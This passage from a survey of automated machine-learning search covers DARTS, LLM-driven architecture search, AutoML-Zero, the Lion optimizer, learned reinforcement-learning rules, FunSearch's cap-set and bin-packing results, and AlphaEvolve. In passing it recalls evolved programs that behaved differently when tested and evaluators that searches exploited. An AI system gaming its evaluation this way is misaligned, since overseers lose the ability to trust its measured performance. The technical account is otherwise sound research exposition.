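Neither argument explains why DARTS would choose noise. Zela and colleagues give a broader account. When DARTS rounds the shares to a single choice, it moves far from the best mixture, which can greatly increase the validation loss if the loss rises steeply around that mixture. They measured this steepness with the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 designs in one space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with test error.

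They proposed stopping the search when the steepness rises quickly, which cut the average error on the noise menu from 6.95% to 4.17%. They also proposed running four searches with different amounts of regularization, which discourages the search network from fitting its training data too closely, and then briefly training each of the four designs to choose between them. This lowered the error to 3.56%. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, object that such a stopping rule easily rejects good architectures. They add a separate skip connection that is always present, so that the search no longer favors the one on the menu for making training easier.

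Wang and colleagues change only how the final operations are chosen after the search. They remove each operation from the trained mixture in turn and keep the one whose removal lowers accuracy the most. This reduced DARTS's error with the full set of operations from 3.00% to 2.61%. The result suggests that much of the failure came from treating an operation's share of the mixture as a measure of its usefulness, a step that had received little attention.

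### Language models as designers

DARTS is still a standard reference point. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), for example, explains gradient-based search through the two-level formula of DARTS. But many searches since 2025 use a language model to propose designs, often for parts of language models.

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) describes Genesys, a system of language-model agents that propose designs, criticize them and write the code. Genesys trains the designs at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs trained at each larger size. It produced 1,162 designs and fully tested 1,062 of them. The best ones beat established designs such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. These results are competitive but not clearly better, and the models are tiny by current standards.

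*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim. Its system, ASI-ARCH, searched for new forms of linear attention, a version of the mechanism that lets a language model relate distant words but needs less computation. The paper reports 1,773 experiments and 105 state-of-the-art architectures, the best of which improves on the earlier DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. That improvement could still be small if Mamba2's own gain is small. With so many experiments, some designs will also beat a baseline by chance. The controls from 2019 would help here. They would involve retraining the winners several times and comparing them with random variations on DeltaNet that get the same training. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*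 (2026).

Evaluating networks with little compute still distorts search results. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) tested a search that scored image networks after a single pass through the training data. When the search started from a network with attention modules, which learn slowly, the best design it found had none. Removing them was right for a network trained for one pass, but a user who planned to train for hundreds of passes might have wanted to keep them.

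*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares both search algorithms and search spaces. A language model writes a network with slots and suggests alternatives for each slot, and a conventional search then chooses among them. Evolution and random search each won on three of six tasks. The choice of search space made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. On a task called CIFARTile, random search reached 11% error after 160 evaluations in the space that the language model had written, compared with 69% after 1,000 evaluations in an existing general-purpose space.

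Choosing among the alternatives significantly improved on the language model's first design in three of the six tasks. With a different language model, Qwen3.6, it improved results on only one task and worsened them on the other five. The largest declines were on two tasks where the model had suggested defective alternatives. Here the language model proposes the alternatives to search over, as people did for NASNet and DARTS, and the search depends just as heavily on their quality.

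## AutoML-Zero and the search for learning algorithms

Random designs do well in neural architecture search because people have already filled the search space with good designs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of that human design. The search must assemble complete learning algorithms from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It has no ready-made layers or built-in training procedure, and in the main experiments every program in the starting population is empty.

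### Programs made of school mathematics

Each candidate program has three functions. Setup runs once and can set the variables' starting values. Predict computes an answer for one example. Learn can then adjust the variables using the correct answer. The functions share a small memory of numbered scalars, vectors and matrices, all zero at the start. Each instruction reads from memory addresses, applies one operation, and writes the result to an address. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives on purpose, so a program that learns by following a gradient has to contain its own formula for the gradient.

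The evaluator trains a program on one example at a time. It places the example's features in memory and runs Predict, then adds the correct label and runs Learn. After training, it runs only Predict on new examples and measures the error, so a program cannot score well by copying the label. The final score is the median result over several tasks.

AutoML-Zero uses the ageing-population search from the earlier work on image networks, drawing ten programs in each round. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, randomizes all the instructions in one function, or changes one argument, such as an address or a constant.

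Good programs are so rare in this space that the search has to test an enormous number of candidates, which is feasible only if each test takes very little compute. A typical task was to distinguish two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes after a random projection had reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so it would need only a few seconds to test 12,800, the number of networks trained in Zoph and Le's entire search. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes for about five days.

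### How rare a working program is

Real and colleagues used random search to estimate how rare successful programs are. On the easiest problem, learning a linear relation between eight input numbers and one output, about one program in $10^7$ did better than a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent. For harder variants, the figure fell as low as one in $10^{12}$. In the terms used earlier, finding such a program takes about 23 to 40 bits of optimization power, compared with roughly 2.5 bits for DARTS in its own space. These figures understate the difficulty, because for this measurement Real and colleagues allowed only the necessary operations and fixed each function at the length of a known solution.

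Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest problem, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer, because it can build on partial successes. When the data came from a small neural network instead of a linear formula, random search found no acceptable programs.

### One task or a hundred

Evolution solved the neural-network problem, but what it found depended on how many tasks each program was scored on. In each task, a "teacher" network with random weights $M$ and $u$ labelled each input $x$ with the number $u\cdot\max(0,Mx)$. When programs were scored on only one teacher, the search produced a program containing the teacher's formula with its weights written in as constants, which solved that task perfectly but was useless for any other teacher.

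With 100 teachers, no fixed set of constants could work. The search now produced a program that learned the weights from examples. Its Learn function amounts to

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\, e\,\big(u\odot h\big)x^{\top},\qquad u \leftarrow u + \eta\, e\, h$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $e$ is the label minus the prediction, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $h$ has a 1 wherever $Mx$ is positive and a 0 elsewhere. The first update is exactly what gradient descent prescribes. The second is an approximation, since the true gradient would use the values $\max(0,Mx)$ in place of the ones and zeros in $h$. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The search had no formula for it, although Real and colleagues had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs.

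The objective with 100 teachers was still narrow, because it covered only one artificial family of equations. But a program that can fit any member of that family has to learn what it needs from data, and it can do the same with other data. Real and colleagues then used this program as the starting point for experiments on images.

### Known techniques, fitted to the task

For a less guided test, Real and colleagues let the Predict and Learn functions each draw on 58 operations and started again from empty programs. The search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and they kept the other nine for comparing the results. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer neural network on these nine pairs. They then tuned the best program, the network and a linear model. On full-size images, the program reached 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for the network and 77.65% for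 the linear model. It also beat both on three other image datasets, leading the network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

This program added noise to its inputs, multiplied input features together in pairs, and rescaled every gradient to length one. For its final predictions, it used the sum of all the weight matrices from training. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques. Summing the weights works because Learn restores the current weights before each update but never runs in validation, so the summed weights stay in place. The program thus behaves differently when tested, as Ofria's self-copying programs did, but here the difference benefits the user.

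Real and colleagues also changed the task to see whether the programs would change with it:

- With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved noise inside the network, which resembles dropout, a standard defence against memorizing the data. None of the 30 control runs with 800 examples did.
- With only 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training. With 100 passes, 3 of 30 did.
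- With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, compared with none of the controls. Real and colleagues do not know why.

Some programs fit the search tasks too closely. A program might set its learning rate to the product of a vector with itself because that happened to give a good value on those tasks, though the value would be wrong on others. Real and colleagues had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

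Nobody would use these programs in place of a modern network. The search space cannot express convolution, for example, and the search would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

### Lion: from small tasks to large ones

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimizer, the part of training that turns gradients into changes in the weights, and found one that was useful in practice. Each candidate program took the weights, the gradient, a learning rate and two variables for storing history, and returned an update. The search could use 45 mathematical functions and started from AdamW, the hand-designed optimizer most people were using, instead of an empty program.

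The space was still hard to search. The best of over two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Evolution beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though each had four times as much compute.

The program that Chen and colleagues eventually chose is called Lion. At step $t$, with gradient $g_t$, weights $w_t$ and a running average of gradients $m_t$, it computes

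$$\begin{aligned} c_t &= \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t\\ w_t &= w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\, w_{t-1}\big)\\ m_t &= \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t \end{aligned}$$

with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$ by default. The sign function discards the size of $c_t$, so every weight moves by the same amount $\eta$, up or down, apart from the term with $\lambda$, which pulls weights towards zero. AdamW stores two running averages for each weight and Lion stores one. In one case this halved the number of chips needed, from 16 to 8.

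The search's raw output was less tidy than this. About 70% of the statements in programs from late in the search had no effect on the output, and software could remove them. The remaining code still included an arcsine, a clipping step and a hyperbolic cosine. The program overwrote the result of the hyperbolic cosine before using it, and deleting the other two did no harm. Three more lines computed the sign of a number by squaring it, taking the square root, and dividing the original number by the result. Chen and colleagues did the final rewriting by hand.

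Chen and colleagues evaluated each candidate program on a small task that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, but the tasks they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger and occupy 512 newer chips for days. They found that a program's score on the small task could keep rising while its performance on a task about 500 times larger fell, which they call meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another. Across 50 runs, those in which it began later tended to yield better optimizers. This fits well with Drexler's claim that strong optimization removes abilities the task does not need. The effect was a problem for Chen and colleagues because they wanted the abilities that the small task did not reward.

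To find programs that would work beyond the small search task, AutoML-Zero tested promising candidates on a task ten times larger. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. AutoML-Zero also simplified the programs, on the intuition that simple ones are more likely to work elsewhere.

On ImageNet, one common image model reached 77.44% accuracy with Lion and 75.48% with AdamW. The gap shrank to 0.65 points when the training images were heavily altered to prevent overfitting, and it was 0.11 points on ResNet-50, an older type of network. Lion cut the computation for pre-training some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google adopted it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. For language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a very large dataset, Lion made no difference to how well they predicted text, but it slightly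 improved their results on other tests. Its advantage may disappear when each update uses fewer than 64 examples.

Lion can be applied this widely because people decided before the search that the candidates would take inputs that any network trained by gradients can supply. Wide applicability does not guarantee good results, however. PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers from an earlier automated search, did worse than AdamW in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

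Earlier hand-designed optimizers had also used only the sign. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates too, which is some evidence that they are useful. That search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and its winner gives more weight to recent gradients than Adam does, which may suit short runs better than long ones. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the abrupt jumps of the sign function can stop some models from converging, and that a later version of Lion smooths them.

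### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and an update rule determines how it learns from the rewards it receives. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) describes an update rule that was learned on simple tasks and transferred to Atari games. A later paper in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) reports learning an update rule on a far larger scale.

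The rule is a neural network. It takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets towards which the agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions. Some predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the search can give them one. Many agents learn in parallel under the current rule, each in its own environment. The system then follows a gradient, as DARTS does, by calculating how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' rewards and changing the rule to increase them.

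Oh and colleagues trained a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, then added these to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103. Both rules also did well on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on and which differ greatly from the other games in what the agent observes and can do. Oh and colleagues report results that match or beat the best existing methods across their benchmarks. The rules improved as the number and variety of training environments grew, much as AutoML-Zero needed many teachers to find a learning procedure.

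Independent tests in 2026 gave more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six tasks to compare Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015. Disco103 had the higher average on two tasks and the lower on four. It scored 1.55 in Breakout against DQN's 9.18, even though Breakout is one of the Atari games used to discover the rule. These agents read the game's memory instead of its screen and trained for much less time than in the original work, so the comparison mainly tests how well the rule works in an unfamiliar setting.

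Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that Disco103 still worked in a simple catching game when the rewards were a thousand times larger or smaller. It got no further than two standard algorithms in a test of exploration with very rare rewards. It seemed to adapt faster than DQN when the controls were reversed, but this advantage disappeared once both stored the same amount of past experience. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, applied the rule to a cooperative cooking game, although it had been discovered using only single agents. Agents trained with the rule scored 9.96 when paired with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained with a standard method for teams.

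Gaspard's main experiment tested whether training games need to resemble real ones at all. Random neural networks generated the physics and rewards of the 16 training games. Agents using a rule trained on these games outperformed agents using an untrained rule on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but did worse than DQN on those six. Training used only 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57, so it is unclear how much more a rule could improve with longer training on such games.

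### Rewriting the algorithms as code

Other 2026 searches use a language model to edit the code of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) banned several standard mechanisms to encourage new ones, and scored each algorithm by training it on five control tasks. After tuning, the best were competitive with established algorithms. The score used the highest reward reached at any point in training, so it did not penalize algorithms whose performance later collapsed.

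Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, improved three standard algorithms on all 26 combinations of algorithm and task they tried. The results depended heavily on the starting code. On nine tasks they ran the search twice, once from their own basic implementation, with a median gain of 20%, and once from a stronger open-source one, with a median gain of 2.6%. On four of the nine, the program evolved from the basic version scored lower than the unmodified open-source code.

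Each of these searches scored its programs on a single task, but the winning programs had a lot in common. For SAC, one of the three algorithms, 16 of the 17 winning programs replaced the usual squared error with a measure that gives extreme errors less weight. Li and colleagues report that some of the winning programs also worked on tasks not used in their search.

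## FunSearch: evolving short programs with a language model

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs as AutoML-Zero does, but changes them with a language model instead of random edits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports applying it to several open problems in mathematics and to a packing problem. Other groups had already used language models to evolve virtual robots and neural networks, but FunSearch improved on the best published results for some of the mathematical problems.

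### Cap sets

The points in FunSearch's best-known problem are lists of $n$ numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, where $n$ is the dimension. Three different points form a line if, at every position in the list, their entries are either all the same or all different. In two dimensions, for example, (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1) form a line. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Omar Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a set of slides by one of the system's developers, lists the small cases:

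| Dimension | Points | Lines | Largest cap set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 117 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,080 | 20 |
| 8 | 6,561 | about 7 million | unknown (at least 496 before FunSearch) |

The points that contain only 0s and 1s form a cap set. Their entries at a given position can never be all different, so three of them on a line would agree at every position, which would make them the same point. This set has $2^n$ points, which is the maximum in one and two dimensions. In three dimensions it has 8 points, but the maximum is 9. One cap set with 9 points consists of all the points $(x,\,y,\,x^2+y^2)$, with the last entry reduced modulo 3.

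Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space in eight dimensions at about $3^{1600}$, roughly the number of ways to choose 512 of the 6,561 points.

### The algorithm

The user supplies an evaluator, a fixed program skeleton, and a first version of the one function that FunSearch will evolve. For cap sets, the skeleton is a greedy procedure. It computes a priority for every point, then goes through the points from highest to lowest priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns priorities, and the score is the number of points in the finished set.

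The first version of the priority function returns 0 for every point. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, which produces exactly the set of points with only 0s and 1s. In eight dimensions, the search therefore starts from a score of 256. The skeleton builds a valid cap set whatever the priority function does, which leaves much less room for exploits than the evaluators for simulated creatures did.

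FunSearch then repeats five steps:

1. It picks one of ten separate populations, called islands, at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores.
2. It puts the two functions in a prompt in order of score. The worse one gets the name `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`. The prompt ends with the first line of a function called `priority_v2`, which has no body yet.
3. Codey, a Google language model trained on code, writes the missing body. It produces four versions for each prompt.
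4. An evaluator puts each version into the skeleton and runs it. It discards programs that crash, take too long or merely call one of the earlier versions.
5. FunSearch adds the remaining programs to the island that their parents came from.

Prompts with two functions worked better than prompts with one, and including more than two helped only a little. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that including several programs lets the model find patterns the programs share.

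The islands reduce the risk that the search gets stuck at a local optimum. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the five islands whose best scores are lowest. It then restarts each of these islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups together the programs that have the same score on every test input. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the probability of choosing group $i$, with average score $s_i$, as

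$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},\qquad T=T_0\left(1-\frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

where $n$ is now the number of programs the island has received, $T_0=0.1$ and $N=30{,}000$. A lower $T$ concentrates the choice on the best group. $T$ falls steadily until the island has received 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1, which gives weaker groups a better chance again. Inside the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to enter the prompt.

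### Why search for programs

As with the 50-point network, regular cap sets tend to have short programs. For example, the formula $(x,\,y,\,x^2+y^2)$ covers nine points. FunSearch evolved a function of fewer than 20 lines that, together with its skeleton, generates a set of 237,984 vectors. A short program cannot describe a large set that has no pattern, so the approach depends on some of the best solutions being regular.

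FunSearch tends to find regular solutions partly because it favours shorter programs when scores are equal. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that a model trained on human-written code tends to write code with similar traits. They loosely describe the combined effect as a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

Ernest Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, objects that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set by trying every possibility. If FunSearch favoured the shortest description, it would produce something like that program, which in eight dimensions would never finish. He is right about the strict definition, but FunSearch stops each cap-set program after 30 seconds, so in practice it favours code that is both short and fast.

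### A better bound, with help from people

FunSearch found an eight-dimensional cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of the 140 runs by Romera-Paredes and colleagues reached 512 points.

They then looked at the order in which the program had added the points. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had five. The evolved function gave a lot of weight to whether certain pairs of entries were equal, such as the second and the last, so the researchers counted the equal pairs, of which there can be at most three. The first 128 points were exactly those with no zeros and at least two equal pairs. With similar rules for the other points, they could write down the whole set without the evolved function. The construction resembles a known construction of the best cap set in six dimensions.

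Mathematicians are usually more interested in how fast the maximum grows. If $c_n$ is the size of the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions, its long-run growth rate is the capacity

$$C=\sup_n\, c_n^{1/n}$$

The points with only 0s and 1s as coordinates form a cap set, so $C$ is at least 2, and Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2017 that it is at most 2.756. The new 512-point set gives a lower bound of $512^{1/8}\approx 2.181$, which is weaker than the 2.2180 that Tyrrell had already proved in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) by combining small cap sets into one in 56,232 dimensions.

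An "admissible set" specifies how to build such combinations. It is a collection of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s, each with the same number $w$ of non-zero entries but in different positions. For any three vectors, there must be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. A larger admissible set can give a better bound on $C$. For vectors of length 12 with seven non-zero entries, the largest possible size is 792. FunSearch found a set of this size in three of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

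The researchers noticed that the winning function treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. To make the code easier to read, they ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for giving high priority to vectors that the skeleton then had to reject. The new function was longer but made the pattern clearer. Rotating the entries within any group left a vector's priority unchanged. They found the same symmetry in the admissible set itself.

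Fewer than 1% of full-size sets of this kind are symmetric, yet all three successful runs found symmetric ones. If each run had drawn a full-size set at random, the chance of all three being symmetric would be less than one in a million. This is good evidence that searching through programs favours regular answers.

The researchers then rewrote the skeleton so that it built only symmetric sets. This made the search space much smaller, which let FunSearch handle longer vectors. It found a full-size set of 3,003 vectors of length 15, then the set of 237,984 vectors of length 24, which raised the bound to 2.2202. For comparison, they gave a conventional constraint solver 1,024 parallel runs of at least 50 hours each. Even with extra constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, the solver did not find the full-size set for length 12.

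FunSearch's improvement was the largest in 20 years, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap between Tyrrell's bound and the upper bound. *X-evolve* (2025), which also evolves programs with a language model, later raised the lower bound to 2.2203 with a still larger admissible set. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, lists a later bound of 2.22175 by Naslund and proves one of 2.2292. Lu improved on Naslund's bound by more than three times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's. Lu's improvement came from a new way of combining the pieces, which FunSearch could not have changed because people had fixed the method in advance.

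### What each part contributed

Finding the symmetric set of 3,003 vectors took about two million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a similar experiment with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400. Most of the progress came early, according to figures for the best run that Davis obtained from one of the developers. The first function gave a set 1,161 vectors short of the maximum. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model and 75 after 88,548 calls. Eliminating it took more than 1.6 million further calls.

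Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the same problem to test the system with individual parts removed, running each version five times. The complete system found the full set twice, and a version with one program per prompt found it once. Three versions never found it: one with a single island, one without evolution (it always used the original prompt), and one without the greedy skeleton. Two successes against none in five runs could easily be chance, but the average size of the sets also fell, by far the most without the skeleton or without evolution.

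The researchers also replaced Codey with StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters. With StarCoder, FunSearch never found the full set, but its sets were still large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound. Random edits did much worse. For these, the researchers wrote a list of mutations similar to those in the search that discovered Lion, and adjusted it so that it could in principle produce some of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, no run had come within 240 vectors of the maximum. This was still better than they had expected, and they take it as a sign that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute a lot.

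### Packing rules that fit their data

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple, common rules are first fit, which chooses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which chooses the bin that would have the least room left. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores each bin for the current item.

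In one set of experiments, item sizes were whole numbers spread evenly from 20 to 100, and each bin had a capacity of 150. FunSearch scored its programs on 20 sequences of 120 items. In the other set, each bin had a capacity of 100, and item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that here peaks at around 40. The table shows by what percentage the number of bins used on held-out tests exceeded a theoretical minimum.

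| Rule | Even sizes, 120 items | Even sizes, 1,000 items | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both standard rules. A reimplementation described in *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) also evolved a rule that beat best fit on the evenly spread sizes.

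Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rule for evenly spread sizes succeeds. The rule puts an item in a bin if that would leave at most 7 units of space. Otherwise, it chooses a bin that would have more than 21 units left, opening a new one if necessary. It never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units. Since the smallest item is 20 units, nearly all such gaps would stay empty. The rule keeps more bins open until items that fit well arrive, so it needs a long sequence to be worthwhile. With fewer than 90 items, best fit was better on average.

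The Weibull rule is much harder to understand. For an item of size $s$ and a bin with $b$ units of free space, it first calculates

$$\frac{(b-m)^2}{s}+\frac{b^2}{s^2}+\frac{b^2}{s^3}$$

where $m$ is the free space in the emptiest bin. It makes this number negative unless the item fits exactly, then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could not tell from the code what this would do, so they ran the rule and compared its choices with those of simpler ones. It behaves roughly as follows: use an exact fit if there is one, otherwise use the emptiest bin already in use if more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise open a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had argued that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. That was true of the cap-set functions,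 but this one had to be studied like a black box.

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if less than $a$ units would remain. If not, it goes into a bin where more than $b$ units would remain, or into a new bin if no such bin exists. After a few minutes of tuning on a laptop, versions of this rule did 0.71% better than FunSearch's on the evenly spread sizes and 0.12% better on the Weibull sizes. They acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them.

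They also say they could find no earlier research on these particular distributions. First fit and best fit are general-purpose rules that assume nothing about the sizes of future items, while FunSearch could adapt its rules to one known distribution. The large gains in the table therefore come partly from comparing specialized rules with general ones.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested how well the specialized rules generalize, using 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. Of the ten rules compared, best fit came first overall and FunSearch's rule for evenly spread sizes came second, close behind on most datasets. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one with a different Weibull distribution. On average it used 113.21% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.85% for best fit. One likely reason is that the rule holds space open for exact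 fits, which are common when bins hold 100 units but rare when they hold many thousands. Adjusting the constants in the code made little difference. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which introduced a rival system that needs only a few thousand model calls, had already found that the Weibull rule did worse than both standard rules when packing 1,000 items into bins that held 500 units.

The Weibull rule does what the researchers asked for on the item sizes they chose, so it is not an exploit. It is more like the AutoML-Zero program that solved a single teacher's task by storing the teacher's weights. The researchers guarded against one kind of overfitting by excluding functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because they wanted rules that worked for sequences of any length. But neither the score nor the tests rewarded a rule for handling other item sizes.

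### Davis's criticism and the human contribution

In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described the results as the first discoveries made in open mathematical problems using large language models. *Technology Review* reported that DeepMind had used such a model to "crack a famous unsolved problem". Davis considers the excitement unwarranted. FunSearch improved lower bounds, but the cap set problem remains unsolved. Reports also emphasised that the mathematician Terence Tao had called the problem perhaps his favourite open question. Davis replies that Tao was mainly asking about upper limits on the size of cap sets, and that Ellenberg and Gijswijt had answered this in 2017.

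Davis's main objection concerns the language model's limited role. Millions of times, the model is given two functions and writes a third, without being told what the larger program does or how well its last function scored. Davis argues that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in this role. He slightly overstates the point when he writes that the model is never told which problem it is working on, because the evolved function has a one-line comment that mentions the cap set, and FunSearch keeps such comments in the prompt. But FunSearch's developers largely agree with him about the model's role. They describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas" and suggest that it makes little use of context about the problem.

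People supplied most of that context. They chose the problem, wrote the skeleton and the evaluator, and knew from earlier mathematics that a larger admissible set would improve the bound. They also noticed the symmetry and rebuilt the search around it. Davis finds this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives almost all the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of both the FunSearch paper and the 2017 proof. Davis adds that the exchange depended on FunSearch producing code that people can read.

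Davis also wondered why the team had used such a simple skeleton and whether reinforcement learning would have worked as well. The developers had tried priority functions that depended on which points were already in the set, but the results were no better. Alhussein Fawzi told Davis by email that they had first tried reinforcement learning directly on the constructions, but it did not scale to large problems. They had not tried it on programs. Davis also asked which other problems the team had tested. The paper does not include this information, so its successes are a poor guide to how often the method would work on a new problem.

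Romera-Paredes and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fast evaluator, a score that gives credit for partial progress, and a skeleton with one separable part to evolve. Davis thought these limits made FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. That forecast has not held up well. According to Omar Fawzi, FunSearch's successor AlphaEvolve had helped make progress on hundreds of mathematical problems by June 2026.

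## AlphaEvolve in mathematics

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve can rewrite more than one short function, and its prompts can explain the problem in detail. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples from the model, where FunSearch needed millions, so each evaluation can use far more computation. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many machines. Google also uses the system on its own computing infrastructure. Anyone can check most of its mathematical results, because they are explicit objects.

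### The loop

The user supplies a working program and an evaluator. Special comments mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The initial code can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. The evaluator can return more than one score.

In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration. A component called the prompt sampler builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's explanation of the problem, which may include equations or whole papers. It can pick at random among alternative wordings to vary the prompts. A language model can also write further instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database.

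The 2025 version used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced a better one. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as combining breadth with depth. Mixing models may also make the suggestions more varied. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones too.

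The model outputs a diff, which is a list of edits that each contain a passage from the parent program and its replacement. A small change to a long program thus needs only a short output. For very short programs, users can have the model rewrite the whole block instead.

AlphaEvolve can evaluate a new program in stages, first on a small test that catches faulty code and then on increasingly hard cases. It drops the program as soon as the results are not good enough. A language model can also grade programs on qualities the user wants that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

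Promising programs enter a database designed to keep the best ones without letting the population become uniform. It combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates by their features and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. The best long program can therefore survive even if a short one scores higher. Using several scores also helps keep the population varied. Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved results on the one score they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel by different measures contain different ideas.

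### Three ways to set up a problem

Suppose a user wants to place 16 points in the plane so as to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest. The most direct approach is to evolve a program that outputs 16 positions, so each call to the language model yields a single arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues began their project this way, on a different problem, and found that the slow model calls limited the search.

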